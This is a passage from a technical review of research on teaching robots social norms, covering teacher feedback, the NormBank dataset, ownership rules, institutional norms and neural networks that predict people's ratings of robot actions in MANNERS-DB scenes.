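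Hsiung and colleagues tested this in a 5-by-10 grid, where the robot had to reach a goal without crossing cells colored to mark prohibited rooms. The teachers were scripted programs, not people. A mix of 70 percent instructions and 30 percent evaluations gave the best compromise, although the exact proportions made only a modest difference. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more evaluation tended to get the robot to its goal more often. One might have expected the reverse, since criticism seems suited to teaching prohibitions and instruction to teaching a route.

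How a teacher evaluated the robot mattered more than the mix. One scripted teacher judged the long-term consequences of the robot's current policy. With this teacher, robots that gave much weight to later rewards reached the goal but broke many norms, while robots that gave them little weight broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal. Another teacher judged only the latest action, assuming perfect behavior from then on, and added a penalty for any immediate violation. With this teacher, robots broke few norms, and those that gave weight to later rewards also reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the robot interpreting all feedback as a comment on its latest action, which is what the second teacher gives.

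Real teachers may be less consistent. *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot* (2023) concludes that people teach such robots in so many ways that the constrained setups common in this research are inadequate tests.

Rosen and colleagues also found that the robot learned faster and performed better when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable to enter instead of how to navigate each one. Such statements resemble survey answers because they link an action to a kind of place. This suggests that teachers should correct the norm where they can, rather than each movement that follows from it.

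### Norms as rewards

Representing norms as a reward function fits poorly with an argument Malle, Rosen and Chi made two years earlier with other colleagues. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, they wrote that rewards for efficiency are stable and easy to measure, whereas the value of complying with a norm is often underspecified and can change. They also warned that a reward function does not by itself distinguish a community's norms from one person's preferences. They therefore proposed using deontic force instead of reward as the common scale.

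Different reward functions can also produce the same behavior, so the rewards a robot has learned are not enough to identify the norms its teacher had in mind.

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, argue that learning norms from rewards alone is too slow. Their agent learns from expert demonstrations which actions are obligatory or permitted in certain states. It must then take the obligatory ones, which greatly reduces the possibilities it has to explore. *MAVRL* continues the research on rewards by inferring one shared reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings, rankings and stops, with a separate likelihood for each type of feedback. This is a more general way to combine feedback, but the objection that a reward is not yet a norm still applies.

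### The burden on teachers

Teaching seems to make people trust a robot more. Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to teach a virtual healthcare robot or just to supervise it over 15 trials. The robot made many mistakes at first and almost none at the end. The early mistakes damaged the teachers' trust less, even when the robot learned slowly, and the teachers took more of the credit for its improvement. But the experimenters controlled that improvement, so the study doesn't show that teaching produces better norms. Tarakli (2026) likewise found that people who were more involved in teaching felt more invested, but that their opinion of the robot depended strongly on its transparency and behavior.

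In *RoboTeach* (Kassem, Gietl and colleagues, 2025), 24 people taught robots where to put objects. They got frustrated with robots that learned slowly, and they gave up sooner on robots that started with poor skills, however fast those robots learned. This is a good argument for starting with a survey, since people may give up on a robot that knows nothing at first before it can show progress.

Cakmak et al. (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, found that when a robot asked questions, it needed fewer examples to learn accurately, and people considered it more intelligent and easier to teach. Ayub and Wagner still limited Pepper to an arbitrary three questions per stop because they expected more questions to annoy people.

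That limit makes teaching a slow way to build a whole norm base. The earlier example of twenty settings required 3,000 intervals. At Pepper's pace, one person could answer a question about each in under three hours, but at three questions per visit, this would take 1,000 visits. Collecting thirty opinions on each norm would take more than 80 hours. Sarathy and colleagues, by contrast, got about 20,000 answers from 360 people online. It makes sense to use a survey for the many ordinary cases and teaching for local rules and exceptions.

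Software can also do some of the teaching. *NormGym* (2026) trains language models on interactions that include sanctions. In one task, a model is given the interaction so far and must judge whether an agent's next move would violate the norm. In another, it picks the norm in force from a list. The environment supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to grade the model's responses. But its designers must first build in the norms, so a model can practice inferring norms there without learning a particular hospital's norms.

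### Whose norms the robot learns

A few teachers can also mislead a robot about their community's norms. A robot that asked one random survey respondent whether talking is permitted in a library would have a 42 percent chance of learning the minority view. If it asked three and followed the majority, the chance would still be 38 percent. Hsiung and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about appropriate behavior and leave the problem to future work, suggesting that the robot might ask people to resolve the disagreement.

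A designer could at least keep the robot from fully trusting any one teacher. Olson and Forbus represent a source's unreliability by leaving part of the evidence uncommitted. If a robot gave a teacher's answer a weight of 0.6, a "no" would produce the interval [0, 0.4] instead of Pepper's [0, 0], and later answers could still change the robot's conclusion.

Giving a teacher's answer a low weight is wrong, however, when the teacher knows something the survey respondents did not. If a librarian permits quiet talking in her own reading room, her answer should count for more than those of a hundred people who saw a picture of another library. When an answer contradicts the draft, the robot must determine whether the teacher holds a minority opinion or the place is a variant with its own norm. Pepper merged the conflicting answers from its two libraries into one interval. Under Malle and colleagues'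 method, it could have split "library" into two variants only if it had found a feature that distinguished them, such as a group study area or a librarian at a desk.

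## Describing a setting by its roles, objects and relations

A customer in a café can sit down with a hot coffee, but a barista on shift generally shouldn't, so whether someone may drink coffee there depends on their role as well as the place. Some researchers therefore attach norms to parts of a situation that recur in many places, such as people's roles, who owns which object and what is going on, rather than to the name of the place. A robot that learned in an office not to throw away other people's belongings could then apply the same rule in a kitchen without a new survey.

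Finer descriptions could also resolve apparent contradictions, such as the conflicting answers that Pepper received in its two libraries.

### Conditions in NormBank

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, collected about 155,000 norms with conditions of this kind, all in text form. Their framework draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as a performance in which people play roles before an audience. Each norm concerns a behavior in one of 129 settings and can depend on four kinds of conditions:

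| Kind of condition | Examples |
|---|---|
| Environment | crowded, night, freezing, a holiday, the country |
| Role | waiter, customer, dentist |
| Attribute of a person | adult, vegan, dizzy |
| Another behavior | working, checking in |

The researchers generated most of the raw data with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They prompted it with phrases such as "Some roles at a casino:" and obtained 928 roles. They also used it to generate behaviors for each setting, including unexpected ones so that the collection would not be limited to typical conduct. After cleaning the data, they had about 113 behaviors per setting.

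Crowdworkers in the United States then wrote the conditions. Each received a setting and a behavior and described when the behavior would be "expected," "okay" or "unexpected." They picked conditions from menus or typed their own, and joined them with AND and OR. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, OR if the person is a patient AND is checking in.

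Ziems and colleagues started from the action, whereas participants in the survey by Sarathy and colleagues saw a place and listed or judged actions. Starting from the action makes people look for exceptions. Ziems and colleagues tested applicants for this before hiring them, by requiring them to agree that carrying a gun can be expected on an airplane, presumably because of air marshals. Applicants also had to choose correctly between OR and AND when combining conditions. For example, eating shrimp in a restaurant is unexpected for someone who is Jewish, Hindu, vegan OR vegetarian. With AND, the norm would cover only a diner who is all four.

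Drinking soda in a restaurant shows how a role changes a norm. A customer can obviously do it. Ziems and colleagues point out that it is typically also fine for a waiter, and fine for someone who is working, but not for a waiter who is working:

| Role | Activity | Drinking soda |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | eating | okay |
| Waiter | not stated | okay |
| Not stated | working | okay |
| Waiter | working | unexpected |

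A robot could not infer the last row from the two above it. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because new information can overturn a conclusion that was reasonable without it. A robot that brings people drinks would need to know both that someone is a waiter and what they are doing before it handed them a soda.

NormBank has 155,423 norms for 70,215 distinct situations, with an average of 2.6 conditions per norm. Most of the conditions are attributes and roles.

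NormBank's labels are a poor match for norms as Malle and colleagues define them. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do, so it mixes norms with habits. "Unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is merely rare. Ziems and colleagues chose these labels because they wanted to describe social life rather than prescribe it, and they warn against using NormBank for advice. An entry also records only what an annotator thought of, so it provides no endorsement rate.

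When outside judges checked a sample of the entries, a majority found only 55 percent fully correct. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in background. One annotator knew that Cambodians honor their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, while another marked the practice as unexpected. All the annotators lived in the same country, although a condition can name any of 195 countries.

### Models trained on NormBank

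Ziems and colleagues trained three small language models to predict the label from the setting, the behavior and the conditions. The best, RoBERTa, matched the annotators' label 75.4 percent of the time, against 74.6 percent for BERT and 71.0 percent for ALBERT. The outside judges would have rejected many of the labels that the models reproduced.

The test is also a weak measure of how well a model handles new kinds of places. No pair of setting and behavior appeared in both the training and the test data, but the same setting could appear in both. A model tested on drinking soda in a restaurant could have seen many other norms for restaurants, as well as norms for drinking soda elsewhere.

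Ziems and colleagues also reversed the task and had models write the conditions that would make a given label true. Judges rated 46 percent of the situations from the best trained model, BART, as correct. A later version of GPT-3, given only seven examples in its prompt, reached 61 percent, which was higher than the human entries scored. Its task may have been easier, since the team found that GPT-3 wrote more conventional situations.

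Training a model on NormBank beforehand raised its score on choosing between two options in moral dilemmas from 64.3 to 71.1 percent, but raised its score on judging anecdotes only from 68.3 to 68.7 percent.

### Rules about ownership

NormBank contains no images, and a robot would have to fill in the conditions from what it perceives. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that does this for one relation, ownership. It stores prohibitions as short rules:

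`forbid trash if ownedBy any`

This rule forbids the robot to throw away anything that belongs to somebody. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids. It also keeps a list of exceptions for particular objects and, for each object, the probability that each person owns it. These probabilities can add up to more than 1 because people can own things jointly. If the robot is 75 percent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person around, the rule applies with probability 0.75. The robot does not throw the wallet away if that probability exceeds a threshold set by the user.

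People teach the robot by talking to it. If someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!" as it picks up a mug, the robot can learn that the mug is Casey's and that this is why it should not pick the mug up.

The robot also generalizes from examples. When a person forbids an action on an object, the algorithm starts with a rule that forbids the action on everything. It then adds conditions to exclude as many permitted objects as possible while still covering the forbidden one. When a person permits something that a rule forbids, the algorithm adds an exception that keeps most of the known prohibitions in place.

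The robot treats directly stated rules similarly. Someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "while I'm using it," so the robot narrows the rule to fit any exceptions it has already learned. It does not extend the rule to everybody's stuff, because a speaker who meant that would probably have said so.

The robot estimates owners in two ways. First, it compares an object with others whose owners it knows, using position, color and when each person last handled the object. Second, it learns from objections by applying Bayes' rule:

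P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot gives a 30 percent chance that a mug is Casey's, nobody else could own it, and the robot's only rule about trash is the one above. Someone then forbids the robot to throw the mug away. The rule makes P(forbidden | owned) equal to 1 and P(forbidden) equal to 0.3, so the robot becomes certain that the mug is Casey's. Now suppose the robot also has a rule against throwing away red objects and, independently, is 50 percent sure that the mug is red. P(forbidden) is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the probability that Casey owns the mug rises only to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, because the mug's color could also explain why throwing it away was forbidden.

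An objection could also mean that the robot is missing a rule. Tan and colleagues' robot looks for new rules if more than 10 percent of what people have permitted or forbidden conflicts with its current ones. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

They tested the system in a simulation with 20 colored blocks, of which three people owned five each and nobody owned the other five. The robot had to learn three rules: not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red ones. It learned what was allowed for all, half or a quarter of the blocks, and the researchers measured how often its rules gave the right answer:

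| | All blocks | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have been right 58.3 percent of the time. With examples for only a quarter of the blocks, the system was poor at identifying prohibitions. Its F1 score, which falls when it misses prohibitions or reports ones that don't exist, was about 0.52 out of 1, even when it knew who the owners were.

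In a second test, the robot learned who owned half the blocks and predicted who owned the other half with about 90 percent accuracy. The simulation made this fairly easy, because each person's blocks lay close together and owners handled their own blocks 100 times as often as other people did. Learning from objections did not improve the result, because the robot was given the owners along with the permissions. Tan and colleagues write that the robot also inferred the correct owners from permissions alone, but they give no figures, arguing that this follows from Bayes' rule.

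When the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, it made 6.3 mistakes on average while learning, compared with 15 for a robot that assumed everything was allowed. The gain was smaller when it had to collect blocks, with 6.3 mistakes instead of 8.75.

The evidence from a real robot is a video of three scenarios with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, and it gives no success rates. In one scenario, a user stops Baxter from discarding a red object by saying, "No Baxter, that's mine!" Baxter then leaves the other red objects alone because it correctly predicts that they are also the user's. In another, Baxter refuses a second user's order to throw away the first user's object. But when the second user claims to be the sole owner, Baxter accepts this and throws the object away, so a liar could get someone else's property thrown away.

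The system also does not represent borrowing, which would require norms that change over time. Its rules apply only to the robot's own actions.

### Norms for abstract roles

Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, write norms that mention no particular person, object or place. They group these norms into institutions, which they define as follows:

I = ⟨Arts, Roles, Acts, Norms⟩

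Arts are artifacts, such as goods or a place to pay, and Acts are actions, such as paying. Each norm applies a qualifier, such as "must use" or "before," to combinations of a role, an action and an artifact. The "Store" institution starts with three norms:

- MustUse((Buyer, GetGoods, Goods))
- MustAt((Buyer, Pay, PayPlace))
- Before((Buyer, GetGoods, Goods), (Buyer, Pay, PayPlace))

The norms for buying require a buyer to take the goods and then pay at the place for paying. To use these norms, someone has to match each abstract term with something present, which Tomic and colleagues call grounding. In their simulated shop, the buyer is a robot named Robby, the goods are a pack of batteries, the place for paying is the cash register, and paying means sending money wirelessly.

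Robby learns by trial and error. A program checks Robby's history of actions against each norm and classifies the norm as fulfilled, violated or neither. In the simplest version, Robby gets its main reward only after fulfilling every norm. The researchers compared two ways of describing the shop to Robby. One uses 162 numbers to cover every item. The other uses 39 numbers and describes in detail only the things that play a part in the institution, so that Robby learns how to treat "the goods" rather than batteries.

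The shorter, abstract description made learning much easier. In a shop with 13 items, only one of ten training runs succeeded with the full description, while nearly all succeeded with the abstract one. Rewarding Robby for each norm separately also helped, even with the full description and an added norm about leaving through the exit after paying. In another experiment, a second robot learned the role of the seller.

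Robby could also apply what it had learned to other objects, buying a drill without retraining when the researchers gave the drill the role of "goods." They then used the same norms in a simulated factory yard, where a robot named Forky had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and leave it at a container's hatch. Forky was the "buyer," the box was the "goods," and leaving the box counted as "paying." Using what Robby had learned in the shop, Forky succeeded in most attempts. Robots trained from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps.

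This is good evidence that a robot can reuse a pattern of behavior, but weaker evidence that it can reuse norms. Nobody in the yard is buying anything, and the experiment did not test whether people there demand anything of Forky. Tomic and colleagues wrote the norms themselves and decided what would count as goods and as paying. A robot on its own would need context recognition to tell that a situation is a sale and who the buyer is. It would also have to follow several institutions at once, since a shopper should both pay and avoid bumping into people, but their system handles only one at a time.

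### More combinations than a survey can fill

Describing settings by their parts produces far more cases than anyone can ask about. Six of NormBank's environmental factors (crowding, cleanliness, noise, privacy, lighting and temperature) have two to four values each, which gives 576 combinations before adding a role or an activity. If the annotators covered every pair of setting and behavior, NormBank has only about 11 norms per pair. Wen and colleagues had the same problem on a small scale when they combined place and role.

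Most combinations don't matter, and annotators mention only the conditions they consider relevant. This makes omissions ambiguous. If an entry permits a waiter to drink soda and does not mention work, the annotator may have thought that work makes no difference, or may not have considered it.

Ownership avoids much of this problem because one rule about other people's belongings covers any number of objects and places. The approach saves the most effort when a single relation determines which norm applies. When conditions interact, as with the waiter's soda, someone has to ask about the combination, or a model has to estimate the answer.

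### Roles and owners that a camera cannot see

To describe a setting by its roles, objects and relations, a robot also has to perceive more than it would to recognize the setting as a library. A uniform may identify a waiter, but an off-duty nurse can look just like a visitor. A robot can't see who owns an object either, and later research has concentrated on inferring ownership.

*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated home with a father, a mother, a son and 34 objects to test the rule that an object belongs to whoever used it last. The rule was right for every object that only its owner used, but for only 60 percent of those that others sometimes borrowed and 11 percent of those that people shared. The paper presents the rule as being in the style of Tan and colleagues, but their robot also considers position, color and objections, so the result is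 not a fair test of that robot.

Their own system gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the history of who used each object, along with each person's family role and occupation. It asks the family when the model is unsure. It identified the owners of 98.8 percent of the objects but needed about 28 questions for 34 objects. Without questions, it identified 57.4 percent, slightly less than the last-user rule's overall 58.8 percent. Roles helped much less than questions did. Without roles, the system was about as accurate but asked five more questions. The researchers also supplied the roles in advance, so the robot did not have to work out who was the father.

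In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) have a four-legged robot infer who owns which objects by watching who handles them over a long period. Given three hours of sitcom footage, their system correctly answered 84 percent of 30 questions about ownership. Accuracy fell to 50 percent when the researchers simulated confusion about people's identities, so mistakes in recognizing people lead to mistakes about what they own. In a real office, the robot went to the right place in at least nine of ten attempts at each of five tasks, such as finding a particular person's backpack.

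Huber and colleagues acknowledge that borrowed objects remain difficult and that long-term records of people raise privacy concerns. A robot that tracks what everyone touches in order to respect their property may violate privacy norms. Both 2026 systems use ownership mainly to understand requests such as "bring me my cup." Neither learns what a robot may do with other people's things, which the rules learned by Tan and colleagues' robot were originally meant to cover.

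A robot does not have to perceive its own role, since its designers can specify it, but that role can matter a great deal to which actions are proper. In *RobotEQ*, Fang, Lian and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge whether a robot's next action would be proper in about 2,000 pictured scenes. In one scene, visitors to a marriage counselor have fallen silent after a quarrel. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, judged that the robot should not prepare to hand them paper towels. The human annotators disagreed, and Fang and colleagues explain that a counseling robot ought to do something to ease the mood.

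Fang and colleagues wrote documents about social norms and gave models the relevant one with each picture, but the models still scored below people. The documents raised the score of ByteDance's Doubao from 60.3 to 69.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to proper and improper actions. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 72, while people scored 92. *NormAct* gave a planner the five best-matching entries from NormBank, which helped less than describing the relevant parts of the scene.

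## Predicting people's ratings directly from the scene

Nobody can survey every combination of place, role, object and activity, so some researchers have people rate a sample of scenes and train a neural network to estimate the ratings for the rest. Hatice Gunes's group at the University of Cambridge has done most of this work. The group's networks predict how appropriate people would find each of the robot's possible actions in a scene. The robot needs no list of norms and doesn't have to identify the setting. Tjomsland and colleagues argue that earlier research concentrated on recognizing the context rather than using that information, so they predict the ratings directly from a scene's features.

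Predicting ratings directly suits norms that depend on distance, which a list of norms handles badly. Vacuuming is worse the closer the robot is to a conversation, but there is no natural cutoff where it becomes wrong. However, an engineer can't look up the network's norm for vacuuming and correct it, because what the network learned is spread over thousands of weights (the numbers adjusted during training).

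### The MANNERS-DB scenes

Tjomsland and colleagues presented the MANNERS-DB dataset in 2020 and published a fuller analysis in 2022. They used video game software to generate 1,000 pictures of a living room with a Pepper robot in it. The pictures all showed the same room but varied in how many people, children and animals were there, where they were and which way they faced, whether some people formed a group, and whether music was playing.

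Online raters scored the robot's actions from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Each action took place either inside a circle around the robot or in the direction of an arrow. Raters judged both versions of vacuuming, mopping and carrying warm food, cold food, drinks, small objects and big objects. They judged picking things up only with a circle and starting a conversation only with an arrow, for a total of 16 actions. They also explained their scores in their own words and, as an attention check, said whether a child or an animal was present. On average, just under 15 people rated each of the 750 scenes used for training and testing.

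The network receives 29 numbers from the simulation instead of the pictures. They include the distance to the nearest child, the size of the group and whether the robot faces each of the three closest people. These numbers are based on everyone's exact position, which a real robot would have to infer from its sensors.

Raters found most actions more appropriate when the robot was farther from people, especially vacuuming, mopping and carrying big objects. The exception was starting a conversation, which they approved of most when the robot and the nearest person faced each other, and also when the two were extremely close. Their approval of such closeness surprised the researchers, because earlier studies had found that people prefer a new robot to keep some distance. The difference may be that the raters were judging pictures of a robot next to someone else, rather than having one next to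 them.

Some ratings also seem to measure usefulness. In an empty living room, serving food scored slightly lower than cleaning, and one rater explained that the robot could do jobs there but had nobody to serve. Being pointless does not make serving food there a norm violation.

The raters' agreement depended heavily on the action. Tjomsland and colleagues computed the intraclass correlation for each action, the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between scenes rather than between people rating the same scene. It was 0.34 for mopping within a circle but only 0.05 for carrying drinks, so about 95 percent of the variation in the ratings for carrying drinks did not come from differences between scenes.

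### Disagreement among raters and lack of data

A robot's prediction of a rating can be uncertain because people disagree or because its training data included few similar scenes. Tjomsland and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. The network stores a normal distribution for each weight, where an ordinary network stores a single number. The distribution's spread shows how uncertain the weight's value remains after training.

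To make a prediction, the program draws a value for every weight and computes the ratings, and it does this 100 times. Each run gives two numbers per action, a predicted rating ŷ and a predicted variance σ̂² of people's ratings around it. The total uncertainty is

Var(y) ≈ [average of ŷ² − (average of ŷ)²] + average of σ̂²

The part in brackets is the epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. It is large when the 100 runs give different ratings. The last term is the aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variation in the ratings themselves. Suppose three runs predict ratings of 2, 3 and 4, each with a variance of 1. The epistemic part is 29/3 − 9, or about 0.67, and the aleatoric part is 1. Collecting more ratings of similar scenes would shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. Sarathy and colleagues make a similar distinction with the width and position of their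 uncertainty intervals.

Nobody tells the network how much people disagree about a scene. It learns σ̂² because training minimizes this penalty for each rating y (along with a term that keeps the weights' distributions close to a starting assumption):

(y − ŷ)² / (2σ̂²) + ½ log σ̂²

A larger σ̂² reduces the penalty for an inaccurate prediction but increases the second term. If half the raters give a scene 1 and half give it 5, predicting a rating of 3 with a variance of 4 gives the lowest total penalty.

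The evidence that these measures work is mixed. In four example scenes, epistemic uncertainty was higher for the rarer kinds, such as a room without people, which made up about a tenth of the data. In a broader test, the network's uncertainty was high for 89 percent of the scenes it got wrong, compared with 5 percent for Monte Carlo dropout, a common shortcut. But Tjomsland and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate only if its error was below 0.1. If that means a tenth of a point on the five-point scale, most predictions must have counted as wrong, because the typical error was about half a point. A robot that asked for help whenever uncertainty was high would then ask in most scenes.

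The aleatoric measure did not detect any disagreement in the real ratings. Tjomsland and colleagues attribute this to high agreement among the raters, which is hard to reconcile with the low intraclass correlations for food and drinks. To show that the measure could detect disagreement, they changed the ratings of seven actions to 1 in half the data and 5 in the other half. The predicted uncertainty then followed the artificial disagreement.

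In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether a scene's features predict disagreement. They trained classifiers to distinguish MANNERS-DB scenes on which raters mostly agreed from those on which they did not. The best classifier scored 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Nine people who tried to predict whether others would agree also scored 50 percent. A scene's features are therefore a poor guide to whether people will disagree about it.

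### Learning actions one after another

The usual measure of accuracy in this research is the root-mean-square error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √(average of (ŷ − y)²)

Root mean square error (RMSE) is measured in rating points and gives extra weight to large errors. Errors of 0, 0, 0 and 2 points have an RMSE of 1, although the average error is 0.5.

Tjomsland and colleagues trained a plain network and a Bayesian one, either on all 16 actions at once or on some actions after others, as a robot might learn them over time:

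| Order of training | Plain network | Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 actions at once | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Eight circle actions, then eight arrow actions | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| One action at a time | 0.97 | 0.63 |

The plain network was slightly better when it had all the data, but it forgot much more when it learned in sequence. The Bayesian network protects what it has learned by scaling each weight's updates by that weight's spread. Weights with little spread after training on earlier actions hardly move, while the others can still change. Some of the increase in the last row comes from having less training data, because each action had only an eighth as many examples there as in the other two rows.

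Tjomsland and colleagues call this precision satisfactory. They do not compare it with the error from always guessing an action's average rating, whatever the scene, but a later study of the same data allows a rough estimate of that error.

### Robots that share part of their learning

That study, *Feature Aggregation with Latent Generative Replay for Federated Continual Learning* (Churamani, Checker and colleagues, 2024), covers several robots that learn in different homes. In federated learning, each robot trains on its own data and sends its network's weights to a server, which averages them and returns the result. In the study, the robots share only the early layers, which extract features from images. The later layers, which turn those features into ratings, stay in the home, so the residents' judgments about what is appropriate are not shared with the server.

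In simulations with ten robots, where the researchers added flipped and rotated copies of the images, sharing all the layers gave an RMSE of 0.42 and sharing only the early ones gave 0.44. Processor time per robot fell from about 19 seconds per round to 2.5. The simulations did not test the privacy benefit because the researchers split a single pool of averaged ratings among the robots, so no home had its own preferences.

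The researchers also had the robots learn the circle scenes first and the arrow scenes second. To limit forgetting, each robot trained a generator that produced artificial image features resembling earlier ones, much as Ayub and Wagner's Pepper had done for places. Churamani and colleagues write that this method, FedLGR, was the best in all their evaluations. But in their own results with two robots and no added images, simply storing and reusing old examples did better, with an RMSE of 0.53 after both groups of scenes, compared with 0.68 for FedLGR.

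The study also reports Pearson's correlation, r, which measures how closely predictions and ratings rise and fall together. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. If s is the standard deviation of the ratings, predictions with a correlation of r have an RMSE of at least s√(1 − r²). Always guessing the average has an RMSE of exactly s. When ten robots shared all their layers, the RMSE was 0.42 and the correlation 0.59, which puts s at about 0.42 / √(1 − 0.59²), or 0.52. (This is approximate because both figures are averages over eight actions.)

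If the test scenes in the 2022 study were similar, its best networks were only about a tenth better than a robot that predicted each action's average rating regardless of the scene. The Bayesian networks that learned in sequence, at 0.53 and 0.63, were no better than that robot.

### Averages and individual raters

A robot in someone's home might do better to predict that person's rating than the average. Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, borrow a method from services that recommend films. They used MannersDB+, an extension of MANNERS-DB with 3,000 living-room scenes, three kinds of robot and 444 raters, about three per scene. Their system predicts the rating that person u gives action a in scene i:

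ŷ = [p_u ⊙ (q_i + h_i) + h_i] · r_a + b_u + b_i + b

Here p_u, q_i and r_a are lists of numbers that the system learns for the person, the scene and the action, and a network extracts h_i from the scene's features. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, so p_u determines how much each aspect of a scene matters to that person. The b terms adjust for generous or strict raters, for scenes that everyone rates high or low, and for the overall level of the ratings.

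Predictions from five networks that used only the scene correlated with individual ratings at about 0.3. When Ozbey and colleagues added the rater as an input, the correlations rose to 0.53–0.57 and the RMSE fell from about 1.27 to 1.09–1.13.

A better network for analyzing scenes would probably not have achieved this. Even a perfect estimate of a scene's effect cannot correlate with single ratings more strongly than the square root of the intraclass correlation. The MANNERS-DB values, averaged over the nine actions, put this limit just below 0.4. If the new raters agreed with each other about as much as the old ones did, the networks were already fairly close to the limit.

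Some of the improvement may have little to do with norms. One person may give more fives than another without wanting the robot to act any differently, and b_u alone would capture that. Ozbey and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement comes from this term. The same raters appeared in both the training and test data, and each rated about 21 scenes, so the result doesn't apply to a visitor whose ratings the robot wasn't trained on.

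The gain from adding information about the rater was much smaller on a second dataset, in which 12 people rated how robots moved around others. Predictions from the scene alone already correlated with the ratings at 0.90 to 0.92, and adding the rater raised this to 0.92 to 0.94. People may agree more about how a robot should move than about when it should mop, although 12 raters are too few to be sure.

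Doğan and colleagues used a language model to sort the reasons raters gave into categories, such as whether people were busy or the robot was too close. Adding the categorized reasons to ratings predicted by GPT-4o lowered the RMSE from 1.21 to 1.09 and raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.57. However, each reason came from the same person whose rating the network had to predict. Someone who writes that the robot is too close has already revealed much of their rating, so a robot would have to ask people for their reasons before it could benefit.

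Predicting individual ratings also differs from identifying norms as Malle and colleagues define them, because a community has to share a norm. A robot that can predict each resident's preferences still needs a way to choose what to do when two residents in the room disagree.

### Separating the room from the people

All the household scenes so far are of a living room, so they can't show how ratings change with the setting. Karpinski and colleagues therefore combined 1,000 living-room scenes with 1,000 office scenes, 200 from each of two large offices, a small office, a hallway and a meeting room. All are computer-generated and contain a Pepper robot. About three people rated nine actions for each image, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

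Their system, EDD, processes the room and its occupants separately:

1. A pretrained segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, finds the people, animals and robots.
2. To make the environment view, the program covers each of them with a plain rectangle. It adds ten decoy rectangles, copied from other scenes in the same location, so that the covered areas don't reveal where people are.
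3. To make the social view, it cuts out the people, animals and robots and places them on a blank background.
4. Two image networks, or encoders, turn each view into a list of 1,280 numbers, h_E for the environment and h_S for the people.
5. A final network joins the lists and predicts the nine ratings: ŷ = g([h_S ‖ h_E]).

Karpinski and colleagues keep the information about the room and give it its own encoder. Because the place partly determines the norms, they consider it a mistake here to remove whatever is specific to a place, as methods for helping a network cope with new places usually try to do.

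The system learns the six locations in sequence, starting with the home. To limit forgetting, it stores 60 old images (5 percent of the training set) and mixes them with the images from each new location, a technique called replay. By the time it reaches the last location, it has about 12 images left from each earlier one.

Karpinski and colleagues compared EDD with three other continual-learning methods and with three small vision-language models, which received a prompt but no training on the ratings:

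| | RMSE | Correlation | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDD | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-VL (1.3 billion) | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (0.5 billion) | 0.86 | -0.16 | -0.01 |
| DUCA | 1.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| DARE++ | 1.42 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| FedLGR | 2.09 | -0.05 | -0.02 |

The last column is the concordance correlation coefficient. Ordinary correlation ignores whether predictions are too high overall or too close together, and concordance does not:

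CCC = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the predictions and the ratings, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. If people rate three scenes 1, 3 and 5 and a network predicts 2.8, 3 and 3.2, the correlation is a perfect 1 but the concordance is 0.2. EDD's concordance is well below its correlation, so its predictions are probably bunched near the middle of the scale.

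### How much the separation adds

EDD looks better in the table than it is, because most of its competitors failed. A robot that always guessed 3 could never be off by more than 2 points, so FedLGR, with an RMSE of 2.09, did worse than a robot that ignored the scene. The same method had errors well below 1 in most of Churamani and colleagues' tests, so something probably went wrong when Karpinski and colleagues adapted it to six locations. Always guessing the average rating would also have beaten DUCA and DARE++. DeepSeek-VL's predictions had almost no correlation with the ratings and still had an RMSE of 0.86, so the error from guessing the average can't be much higher than that. EDD's RMSE of 0.78 is about 9 percent lower than DeepSeek-VL's.

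A fairer test compares EDD with a network that looks at the whole picture and is otherwise trained in the same way:

| | Whole picture: RMSE | Separate views: RMSE | Whole picture: forgetting | Separate views: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In sequence, with replay | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| In sequence, without replay | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| All locations at once | 0.75 | 0.76 | – | – |

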